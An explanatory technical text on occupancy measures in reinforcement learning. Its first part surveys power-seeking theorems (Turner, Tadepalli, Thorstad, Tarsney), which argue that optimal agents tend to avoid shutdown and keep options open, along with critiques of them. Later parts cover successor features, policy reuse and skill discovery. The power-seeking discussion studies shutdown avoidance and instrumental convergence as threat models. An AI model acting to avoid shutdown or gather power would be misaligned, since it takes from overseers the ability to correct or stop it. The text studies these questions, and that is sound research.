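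So every reward function that favours L1 is paired with a different one that favours R1. Turner and colleagues define a reward function's *orbit* as the set of all rearrangements of its values among the states. They say that s has at least as much POWER as s′ for *most* reward functions if, ignoring ties, at least as many rearrangements in every orbit favour s as favour s′.

"Most" can therefore mean only half. With the four rooms alone and γ = ½, there are four ways to give one room a reward of 1 and the others 0. Two favour L1 and two favour R1. There are six ways to give two rooms a reward of 1 and the others 0. One favours L1, three favour R1 and two are ties.

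The same argument works when the reward is uncertain, by rearranging the whole distribution. If the rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, rearranging them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the orbit has a single member and the comparison holds outright. This is why L1's 11/18 could not exceed R1's 2/3, and the same order would hold if any other distribution replaced the uniform one.

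Comparing two actions requires an extra condition, that the agent can reach the states following each action only by taking that action at the start. If this holds and the outcomes of one action contain a copy of the outcomes of the other, then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second across the rearrangements of any reward function. The houses satisfy the condition, so at every γ the right door is optimal at least as often as the left one. The three rooms in a row don't, because the agent can reach rooms 2 and 3 whichever room it enters first. The result compares only the two actions with each other. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, the right door is still optimal only about 47% of the time.

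Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* when the majority is larger than half. In their simplest example, from the video game Pac-Man, the player can either die at once or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have values 10, 5 and 0 in some order, dying is best in two of the six orders and surviving in four. In general, if n suitable swaps turn each reward that favours the smaller set into n rewards that favour the larger one, and no reward is produced twice, then at least n times as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

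### Long-run state distributions and shutdown

For discounted rewards, a copy has to match step by step. Adding a corridor between the hall and the rooms of the right house would break the match with the left house, even though it would still lead to the same two rooms.

As γ approaches 1, such delays stop mattering. Turner and colleagues replace each occupancy measure f with the limit of (1−γ)f, which gives the long-run share of time in each state, and call these limits *recurrent state distributions*. In the two-state example, alternating gives (½, ½), and moving once and then staying gives (0, 1), because the one step in A no longer counts. In this limit, the agent maximizes average reward per step.

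The main theorem compares two sets of long-run distributions. Suppose one set contains a copy of the other, and every other non-dominated distribution uses only states that neither set uses. Then across the rearrangements of any reward function, the larger set contains an optimal distribution at least as often as the smaller one. Distributions outside both sets may be optimal even more often.

In a special case, the agent can stay forever in a given state or in at least one other. Most reward functions then make it optimal to end up somewhere other than the given state. A robot could still pass through that state, for instance by pausing in the middle of a room and then moving on. If the state is terminal, the robot can't leave it, so it must never enter that state if it is to end up elsewhere.

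This is the basis for the claim that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. In many models, shutdown is a terminal state, while staying active lets the agent reach many other states where it can stay. An agent might have 1,000 states where it can stay permanently, including shutdown, with no better cycles between them. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the probability that shutdown is best is 1 in 1,000.

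The theorem covers average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1, not a fixed discount rate such as γ = 0.99. POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so a strict difference in POWER at the limit also holds for γ close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to later work whether the same holds for optimality probability. They also point out that their theorem predicts where an optimal agent settles, not which action it takes first.

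### Do real systems have optimal policies?

A dispute about advanced AI motivated this work. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with a wide range of final goals. This is the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Turner and colleagues wanted to replace intuitions about it with proofs. They conjecture that, with γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

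The theorems assume that the agent finds an optimal policy, which real programs rarely do. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and each side then offers a vast number of actions. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one final state, one to a second, and all the rest to a third. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two actions on the right that lead to the first and second states. It can then expect only the third state's average reward of 1/2 on the right, so going left is better for it.

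Turner and colleagues handle such cases by replacing the optimal policy in the definition of POWER with the best policy the agent knows for each reward. An agent can then gain power by learning as well as by moving.

Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes some parameters, such as the values of outcomes, and returns the probability of choosing each outcome. Such a procedure is *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if a rearrangement of the parameters turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely. The pairing argument then works as before, so most settings make B more likely than A.

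A procedure that picks the outcome with the highest value is retargetable from dying to surviving in Pac-Man, because swapping the values of death and the cherry changes its choice. A procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random also satisfies the definition, because it survives two-thirds of the time whatever the parameters are. A procedure that always dies does not satisfy it. "Tending to seek power" can require very little here, since even a random procedure with no goals ends up in the larger set more often.

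Turner and Tadepalli illustrate retargetability in learning algorithms with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and rewards are rare. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too little to get out of the first room. Changing the rewards elsewhere can't make it leave, so it isn't retargetable in this respect. An algorithm that explores further would stay only if the reward for the key in the first room were higher than the reward for a sword in another room, and swapping the two rewards would make it go for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, because people want general systems they can direct to many tasks.

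This is a good reply to the objection about optimality, but extending it to future systems is still conjecture. Turner and Tadepalli say they are speculating when they suppose that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent. They also list cases in which their results give no cause for concern, such as an AI whose goals match human interests, or one that is retargetable over its immediate actions but not over final outcomes.

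Turner has since warned against treating a reward function as a trained system's goal. In many training methods, the reward determines how training adjusts the policy's parameters. The trained policy doesn't necessarily pursue reward, especially in situations that differ from training. In 2023 he described one of his extensions of the theorems as technically correct but practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

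### Does counting reward functions predict behaviour?

Even for an optimal agent, a result that holds for most rearrangements of the rewards does not show what the agent will probably do. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, considers two readings of "most". If the claim is about one agent, it has no bearing on what that agent does. An agent rewarded only in L1 goes to L1, even though swapping the rewards would send it to R1. If the claim is about the systems that designers might build, it needs evidence about which rewards designers choose, and the theorems provide none.

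Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may be hard to find one of the rearrangements that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is possible, but counting rearrangements doesn't measure how hard it is. Thorstad gives the analogy of someone deciding whether to help, mug, insult or murder an old lady. Three of the four options are immoral, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to choose one of them.

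His most instructive objection concerns how the modeller defines the states. The modeller could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of what lies behind each of the other two doors, so most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland over going through either door.

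Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If a sophisticated agent would regard all the Dreamland states as much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour. If the agent would go to Dreamland, designers can easily make the agent harmless by building it. The first half is stronger. An agent whose reward in Dreamland is 0 wouldn't be attracted there, however many states Dreamland had, so the second half offers designers little practical help. But the theorem's count would still favour Dreamland, which is a good reason not to use the count as a forecast.

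Once designers have fixed what the agent observes and which actions it has, the environment determines the model, so modellers arguably aren't free to split states as they like. But the result still depends on what the agent observes. Suppose the state includes a record of every button the agent has pressed, and the record continues even after the agent is switched off. With two buttons and ten steps, each first press leads to 512 possible final records. If the reward can be any function of the final record and depends on nothing else, swapping the rewards of the two sets of records shows that neither first press is favoured, even if one of them switches the agent off.

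Rewards that depend on actions raise a similar problem. When each state-action pair can have any reward, every deterministic policy's measure is non-dominated, so tendencies that result from the frontier's shape under state rewards may weaken or disappear.

### From keeping options open to taking control

Avoiding shutdown is also very different from taking power over people. Thorstad separates three claims that are often conflated in arguments about AI risk: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, with catastrophic results. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

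The theorems mostly support the first claim and a version of the second that applies to keeping options open. POWER measures how well an agent can do by its own reward function, so it needn't involve control over anyone else. An agent can even gain POWER by switching itself off, as in the earlier example of a certain reward in the terminal state.

An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent maximises the sum of its utilities over them. The agent strips a region of resources whenever it gains more utility elsewhere than it loses there. Thorstad replies that this is unsurprising for an agent that doesn't care about the region where people live. If its designers give that region a high weight, the agent moves resources into it instead. The model doesn't explain why the weight should be low.

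Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses the informal argument that designers will fail to give AI systems the right goals. He accepts that mistakes are common. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. But he argues that a catastrophe would require a much larger error than, say, making a system care slightly too much about people drinking green tea. As evidence that language models understand such limits, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused. This is weak evidence about what a system would do when pursuing a goal on its own, because answering a moral question correctly is a different task from acting on the answer.

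The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined how much one can predict about agents without assuming much about their designers. According to Thorstad, Gallow found a bias towards only a few things, such as preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less to chance. He also argued that disempowering humans might not preserve an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

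Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea in a more general setting. The agents maximise expected utility in finite decision trees, where utility can be any function of the final outcome and needn't be a discounted sum of rewards. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws the utilities at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no range of utilities. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting, but also proves that no such goal can rank every pair of options.

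Which of two options has more POWER can depend on the reward distribution, which suggests why a complete ranking is hard to get. Suppose one option lets the agent choose freely between two final states, and the other lets it pick three of five final states and then gives it one of the three at random. With uniform rewards, both have POWER 2/3. If each reward is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the free choice is better, at 0.19 against 0.17. If each reward is 1 with probability 0.9, the other option is better, at 0.997 against 0.99. The free choice lets the agent make better use of a rare high reward, while picking three of five states protects it better against a rare low one.

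The ambiguity matters less when one option lets an agent obtain any outcome it likes with near certainty, because no other option can then be much better for it, whatever its utility function. Tarsney therefore argues that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. For agents with more ordinary choices, we may not be able to say which option gives more power without knowing something about their goals.

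## Working with occupancy measures when there are too many states

The methods so far store at least one number for every state. A simulated robot arm with two joints has a state of four numbers, an angle and a speed for each joint. Dividing the range of each into 100 intervals gives 100 million states, and one policy's successor representation would have 10¹⁶ entries. For problems of this size, a program has to estimate occupancy from samples and compress the result.

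### Estimating occupancy from samples

The simplest way to estimate an occupancy measure is to run the policy many times, add γᵗ to a state's total for each visit at time t, and average over the runs. Long runs have to be cut off, which causes the truncation error described earlier. One way to avoid this is to stop with probability 1−γ at every step, starting at time 0, and record only the state where the run stops. A run stops at time t with probability (1−γ)γᵗ, so the recorded state is a draw from the normalised measure.

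Under the alternating policy, B's share of the normalised measure is 1/3 when γ = ½. An estimate of this share from 1,000 runs is typically off by about 0.015. Rare states need far more runs. Estimating a share of one in 10,000 to within about 10% takes around a million.

When states are continuous, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same one, so counts of visits to individual states are nearly all zero. *Proto-Value Networks* (2023) gives this as a reason to use the *successor measure*, the expected discounted number of visits to any chosen set of states, such as all positions of the arm within a centimetre of a target.

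Temporal-difference learning doesn't have to wait for a run to end. After a step from s to s′, the program moves its estimate for s part of the way towards one visit to s plus γ times its estimate for s′. Suppose the agent alternates, all estimates start at zero, and each update goes halfway:

- A to B: the target is (1, 0), so the estimate for A becomes (½, 0).
- B to A: the target is (0, 1) + ½ (½, 0) = (¼, 1), so the estimate for B becomes (⅛, ½).
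- A to B: the target is (1, 0) + ½ (⅛, ½) = (17/16, ¼), so the estimate for A becomes (25/32, ⅛).

With more steps, the estimate for A approaches the correct value, (4/3, 2/3). If transitions are random, the updates have to get smaller over time, or the estimate will keep fluctuating.

If the program keeps an estimate for each state-action pair, it can also learn about a policy that the agent isn't following. It takes the transition from the data and the next action from that policy.

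In a large problem, a neural network replaces the table. In *Proto Successor Measure*, Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict how densely a policy's future visits fall on each state-action pair, relative to how often the pair occurs in the data. The first part of their training loss raises the predicted density at the agent's current pair. The second part picks another pair at random from the data and pulls the predicted density there towards γ times the density predicted for that same pair from the agent's next pair. The random pair doesn't have to match the current one exactly, because the first part of the loss uses the current pair itself.

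### How errors in the transition model grow

Another approach is to estimate the transition probabilities and solve the flow equations with them. Let d be a policy's normalised measure under the true transitions T and d̂ its measure under the estimated transitions T̂. Both satisfy the flow equations with the same start, and subtracting one set from the other gives

d̂ − d = γ T̂ᵀ(d̂ − d) + γ (T̂ − T)ᵀd.

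Now add up the absolute values on each side. Multiplying by T̂ᵀ cannot increase the total, so the first term on the right contributes at most γ times the total error in d̂. If the estimated probabilities for any state and action differ from the true ones by at most ε in total, the second term contributes at most γε. Therefore

total error in d̂ ≤ γε/(1−γ).

Suppose an agent always stays in A, but the model gives it a 0.01 probability of moving to B at each step and then staying there. The model's probability of staying in A is 0.01 too low and its probability of moving to B is 0.01 too high, so ε = 0.02. At γ = ½ the bound is 0.02, and the actual error is 0.0198. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 1.98, and the actual error is about 1, because under the model the agent spends about half its discounted time in A. If each step in A earns 1 and each step in B earns 0, staying in A is worth 100, but the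 model's estimate is about 50.

The second term in the derivation weights each state's error by how often the policy visits that state, so a bad estimate for a state the policy never reaches does no harm.

A wrong model can do more harm when it is used to choose actions than when it is used to evaluate a fixed policy. Chehade and colleagues score a set of stored policies and act on the best score. They bound the extra loss from a wrong transition model by 4γ²Bδ/(1−γ)², where δ is half of ε and B is a limit on the size of the estimated values. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and B = 100, the bound is about 39,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss can't exceed 100, so at long horizons the bound guarantees nothing and only a test can show how well the model works.

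### Successor features

A designer often cares about only a few aspects of behaviour, such as energy used, distance covered and collisions. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step by a short list of such features, φ. The *successor features* of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these features:

ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

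when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ · w, then taking a in s and following the policy afterwards is worth ψ(s, a) · w. A new reward only requires a new w, which a program can fit to observed rewards by ordinary regression.

Each total is the dot product of the state-action occupancy measure with one feature, so ψ is a linear compression of the measure. Nothing is lost if there is one feature for each state-action pair. With only one for each state, ψ is Dayan's successor representation, which doesn't record how often the agent takes each action. Barreto and colleagues note that ψ satisfies a Bellman equation with the features in place of the reward, so temporal-difference learning works for ψ too. They add that if only a few transitions can ever carry a reward, one feature for each is enough. On the four-room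 grid, three possible reward locations would need three features instead of 104.

The compression hides frontier points in the same way as summing over actions did. If time spent in B is the only feature in the two-state example, the totals are 0 for always staying, 1 for moving once and ⅔ for alternating. Alternating falls between the other two, so no weight makes it strictly best. As shown earlier, using only the number of moves hides the policy that moves once, and using both features hides none of the three.

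The loss matters when the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features. Suppose each move between states earns 1 and staying earns 0, but the only feature is time in B. Regression on equal amounts of data from all four state-action pairs gives B a weight of ½, the average reward there. The program therefore moves to B and stays there, which earns 1, while alternating between the states would earn 2.

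The error is smaller when the features nearly fit the reward. If the fitted reward is within η of the true one for every state and action, every policy's estimated return is within η/(1−γ) of its true return, so the policy with the highest estimated return has a true return within 2η/(1−γ) of the best. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) also shows that guarantees are possible for rewards outside the span of the features.

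### Generalised policy improvement

Given a library of policies and a new reward, a program could evaluate each policy from the start and follow the best one. Barreto and colleagues do better with *generalised policy improvement*. In each state, the program:

1. computes ψ(s, a) · w for every stored policy and every action
2. finds the highest of these numbers
3. takes the action that goes with it, then repeats the process in the next state.

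Suppose the library has two policies, always stay and always move, and the new reward is 1 in B and 0 in A. The table gives the value of taking each action once and then following one of the stored policies.

| Stored policy | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Always move | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 | 4/3 |
| Higher of the two | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 |

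The program moves in A and stays in B. This policy is optimal and earns 1 from A, while the stored policies earn 0 and 2/3, so the program has found a frontier policy that wasn't in its library.

Barreto and colleagues prove that, when the value estimates are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. If the estimates are off by up to ε, it can fall short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1−γ), which is 200ε at γ = 0.99. If the stored policies were optimal for their own rewards, the loss compared with the best possible policy is also bounded. Apart from estimation error, the bound is 2/(1−γ) times the length of the longest feature vector times the distance from w to the nearest stored task's weights. With γ = 0.9, feature vectors of length 1 and a distance of 0.1, the loss is at most 2.

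Generalised policy improvement can still miss the best policy, because it evaluates changing only one action before returning to a stored policy. Suppose three rooms lie in a row, the agent starts in the first, only the third gives a reward, and the only stored policy is to stay put. Moving to the second room and staying there earns nothing, the same as staying in the first, so the method has no basis for preferring to move. Adding a stored policy that walks to the third room solves this.

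In one of their experiments, a simulated agent moved through four rooms, collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones, while the value of each kind of object changed 250 times. The agent's average return with successor features and generalised policy improvement was more than twice its average return with an earlier method for reusing policies.

### Building a library that covers every weighting

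The examples raise the question of which policies to store. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) choose them with optimistic linear support, the method described earlier for listing a frontier. The features replace the objectives, so their weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For each weighting the method picks, the program learns a policy and stores its successor features, until no corners are left to try.

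Any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used to learn the policies. If each policy it finds is optimal, the finished library contains an optimal policy for every allowed weighting, and generalised policy improvement also produces an optimal policy. If each policy is within ε of optimal, the library contains a policy within ε of optimal for every allowed weighting. The program can combine policies before the library is complete because it stores ψ for each state and action, not only the totals from the start.

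Alegre and colleagues tested this on a submarine game with a tradeoff between a treasure's value and the time needed to reach it. After learning three policies, their program could combine them to produce every policy in the complete set. On a robot-arm task with four features, it solved the problem after five policies, and the rival methods had not matched it after three times as many.

Alegre and colleagues restrict the weights on the grounds that scaling a reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. But scaling can't make a negative weight positive, which is why the earlier list for time in B and number of moves left out the policy of always staying. A designer who wants to allow penalties can add a copy of each feature with its sign reversed, though this doubles the number of features.

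### Why diverse skills are not enough

Another line of work, *skill discovery*, builds a library without rewards by training several policies, called skills, to visit different states. Many methods do this by maximising the mutual information between states and skills, which measures how much knowing the state an agent visits reduces uncertainty about the skill it is using.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, work out which policies this produces. The mutual information equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each skill's state distribution from the skills' combined state distribution. Maximizing it therefore means using only policies whose state distributions are as far as possible from the combined one. These distributions all lie at vertices of the set of achievable state measures, so each policy is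 optimal for some state reward.

The learned skills don't cover all the vertices. Every skill in use must be equally far from the combined distribution. With n states, that distribution has n−1 free parameters and the common distance is one more unknown, so n skills are enough to determine them all. Any further skill would be the same distance away only by coincidence. Under a condition that rules out such coincidences, the method finds at most n distinct skills, while there can be up to mⁿ vertices with m actions per state. On the four-room grid, it would find at most 104 skills, however many the designer asked for.

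A small example shows what can go missing. An agent chooses one of three doors and ends up in one of three rooms for good, with these probabilities:

| Door | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Maximising mutual information gives X and Y a probability of ½ each. Their divergence from the average is 0.62 and Z's is only 0.04, so Z gets no probability. But if the reward is in room 3, Z is the best choice and earns twice as much as X or Y. In this case the method finds only two skills, even though all three doors are vertices.

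Eysenbach and colleagues also show that the skills' combined state distribution is the best starting point for adapting to an unknown reward in the worst case, if the difficulty of adapting is measured by the divergence from that starting point. They acknowledge that this is an idealised model of learning, because a real program adjusts the parameters of a policy and can't move directly from one state distribution to another.

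They use the name *vertex discovery problem* for finding the smallest set of policies that covers every vertex, and they knew of no tractable algorithm that solves it exactly. Alegre and colleagues reply that their method does, if each state has its own feature. Non-negative weights are enough in this case, because requiring state rewards to be positive doesn't change the frontier. But the four-room grid would then need 104 features, which would probably create too many corners for the method to finish.

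### One model for many policies

A library needs separate successor features for each policy. In 2021, Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed *forward-backward representations*, in which one model covers a family of policies, each labeled by a list of numbers z. The model consists of two learned functions, F and B, whose outputs have the same length as z. For the policy with label z, the density of future visits to s′ after taking action a in s, again relative to the data, is approximately F(s, a, z) · B(s′).

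For a new reward, the program sets z to the average of r(s′)B(s′) over the data. The value of an action is then F(s, a, z) · z, because the predicted visits, each multiplied by its reward, add up to this dot product. The program takes the action with the highest value. Training adjusts F and B so that the predicted visits match those of the policy that chooses actions this way.

If the match were perfect, the policy would be optimal for every reward, but short lists can't make it perfect. With lists of length 1, the predicted visits from A and from B would be multiples of each other. The actual visits under the alternating policy are (4/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 4/3), which are not multiples, so the lists need at least two entries. An exact model of the four-room grid needs lists with 104 entries.

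Agarwal and colleagues object that calculating the policy's label from the reward can discard information about the task, and that maximising over estimated values during training can lead to overestimates. Their own method starts from the flow equations. All solutions of a system of linear equations have the form of one fixed solution plus a weighted sum of basis vectors. In the two-state example, the state-action measures from A are

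(2, 0, 0, 0) + u (−2, 1, 1, 0) + v (−3, 2, 0, 1)

where u and v are the counts for staying in B and moving from B, as before. The three vectors depend only on the environment and the start. A new reward therefore leaves a linear program with two unknowns, in which the only constraints are that no count may be negative. The paper works through an example with two states and two actions in much the same way.

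For larger problems, a neural network learns the fixed solution and the basis for all starting pairs together. It trains on many policies generated from random seeds, each of which fixes one action in every state. On a grid with four actions, such a policy soon gets stuck in a loop, because the action in each new cell has a one in four chance of sending the agent straight back. Few of these policies resemble the long, direct routes on the frontier. This wouldn't matter with an exact basis, since a few measures in general position determine all the others, just as three corners determine the plane of the triangle. But a learned basis is only approximate, and its errors may be larger for the frontier policies, which matter most.

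The full basis for the four-room grid has 312 vectors for a single start, but the networks in the main experiments use 128 dimensions for far larger problems. So the claim that the basis represents every possible behaviour holds in theory but not for the trained network. Agarwal and colleagues say it remains unclear how large the representation should be.

### How close the policies come to optimal

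Agarwal and colleagues compared four methods on 16 tasks with simulated bodies, such as making a two-legged walker stand, walk, run or flip. Each method was trained on exploratory data without rewards, then given the reward for each task with no further practice. The Laplacian method derives its features from a random walk, and HILP concentrates on reaching goals. The returns are averages over four tasks for each body, with five training runs per method, and cannot exceed 1,000.

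| Body | Laplacian | HILP | Forward-backward | Proto Successor Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 137 | 348 | 595 | 689 |
| Cheetah | 317 | 194 | 586 | 626 |
| Quadruped | 601 | 290 | 569 | 619 |
| Point mass | 501 | 308 | 427 | 514 |

The new method has the highest average for every body, but a few tasks account for most of its lead over the forward-backward method. The forward-backward method does better on seven of the twelve walker, cheetah and point-mass tasks. The new method's largest gains are on flipping the walker (641 against 206) and moving the point mass to the top right (730 against 275).

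The averages also hide failures. The new method scores 984 at making the cheetah walk, which is close to the limit, but only 43 at moving the point mass to the bottom right. The paper gives no optimal scores, so a return of 352 for making the walker run could be poor or close to the best possible.

Comparing against a policy trained for the task itself gives a better idea of the shortfall. Chehade and colleagues do this in a revised version of their paper, which cites work from 2026. They had 39 stored policies for a simulated robot, each trained to reach a different goal, and tested the robot on a new goal with a circular barrier to avoid on the way. Their program applies generalised policy improvement but subtracts a penalty for each stored policy's probability of hitting the barrier. They trained the comparison policy on the new goal and barrier for 750,000 steps, which took about 40 minutes.

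| Policy | Reached the goal | Hit the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the task | 99.7% | 24% |
| Stored policies, low penalty | 63% | 36% |
| Stored policies, medium penalty | 37% | 29% |
| Stored policies, high penalty | 10% | 9% |

With the low penalty, the stored policies hit the barrier more often and reach the goal less often than the trained policy. With the high penalty, they rarely hit the barrier but also rarely reach the goal. The trained policy is an imperfect standard because it exceeded its own 10% limit on hitting the barrier. The test also covers only one new goal and one kind of hazard. It still shows that reusing policies without further training can greatly reduce performance.

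Part of the problem is that a combined policy can have an occupancy measure unlike those of the policies it combines. In the earlier example, always staying gives 0 discounted visits to B and always moving gives ⅔. Combining them under the reward for B produces a policy that moves once and then stays, which gives 1. If B were dangerous and discounted visits to it were limited to ⅔, the combined policy would exceed the limit even though both stored policies meet it. Chehade and colleagues recommend measuring this mismatch by running the combined policy.

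### Practical checks

**Held-out rewards.** The most informative test uses rewards that played no part in training or in choosing the features. These should include penalties, rewards that depend on actions, and some rewards that the features can't fit exactly. In a small environment, value iteration gives the optimal return for each reward. In a large one, the best available substitute is a policy trained on that reward alone. Barreto and colleagues report some of their results on a scale where 0 is an untrained agent and 1 is an agent trained only on the task being tested, which makes the shortfall easy to read. The result on the worst reward deserves as much attention as the average, since missing a vertex may affect only a small share of rewards.

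A feature that always equals 1 must have a discounted total of 1/(1−γ) under every policy and from every state, so an estimate with a different total is wrong. After three updates, the entries of the temporal-difference estimate for A added up to only about 0.91, when the correct total is 2. Negative visit counts are also a sign of error, and models built from dot products can easily produce them.

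A program can also compare ψ(s, a) with φ plus γ times the prediction at the following step. The average gap for each state and action should be close to zero on transitions that weren't used in training. But small gaps can add up. If each is 0.01 and γ = 0.99, ψ can be wrong by 1. Comparing ψ with the totals from some complete runs of the policy would reveal this error.

**Data coverage.** Suppose the data contain no examples of moving from B, and the model predicts that the agent stays in B when it tries to move. Under the model, the alternating policy has the state measure (1, 1) instead of (4/3, 2/3). The entries still add up to 2 and satisfy the model's own flow equations, so checking the total doesn't reveal the error. It is more useful to count how often the data contain the state-action pairs that the new policy is supposed to visit. If the counts are low, the prediction is mostly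 a guess. Good results on well-covered data are weak evidence about this situation. In their grid tests, for example, Agarwal and colleagues started the agent in uniformly random cells and had it act at random, which gave them data on every state and action.
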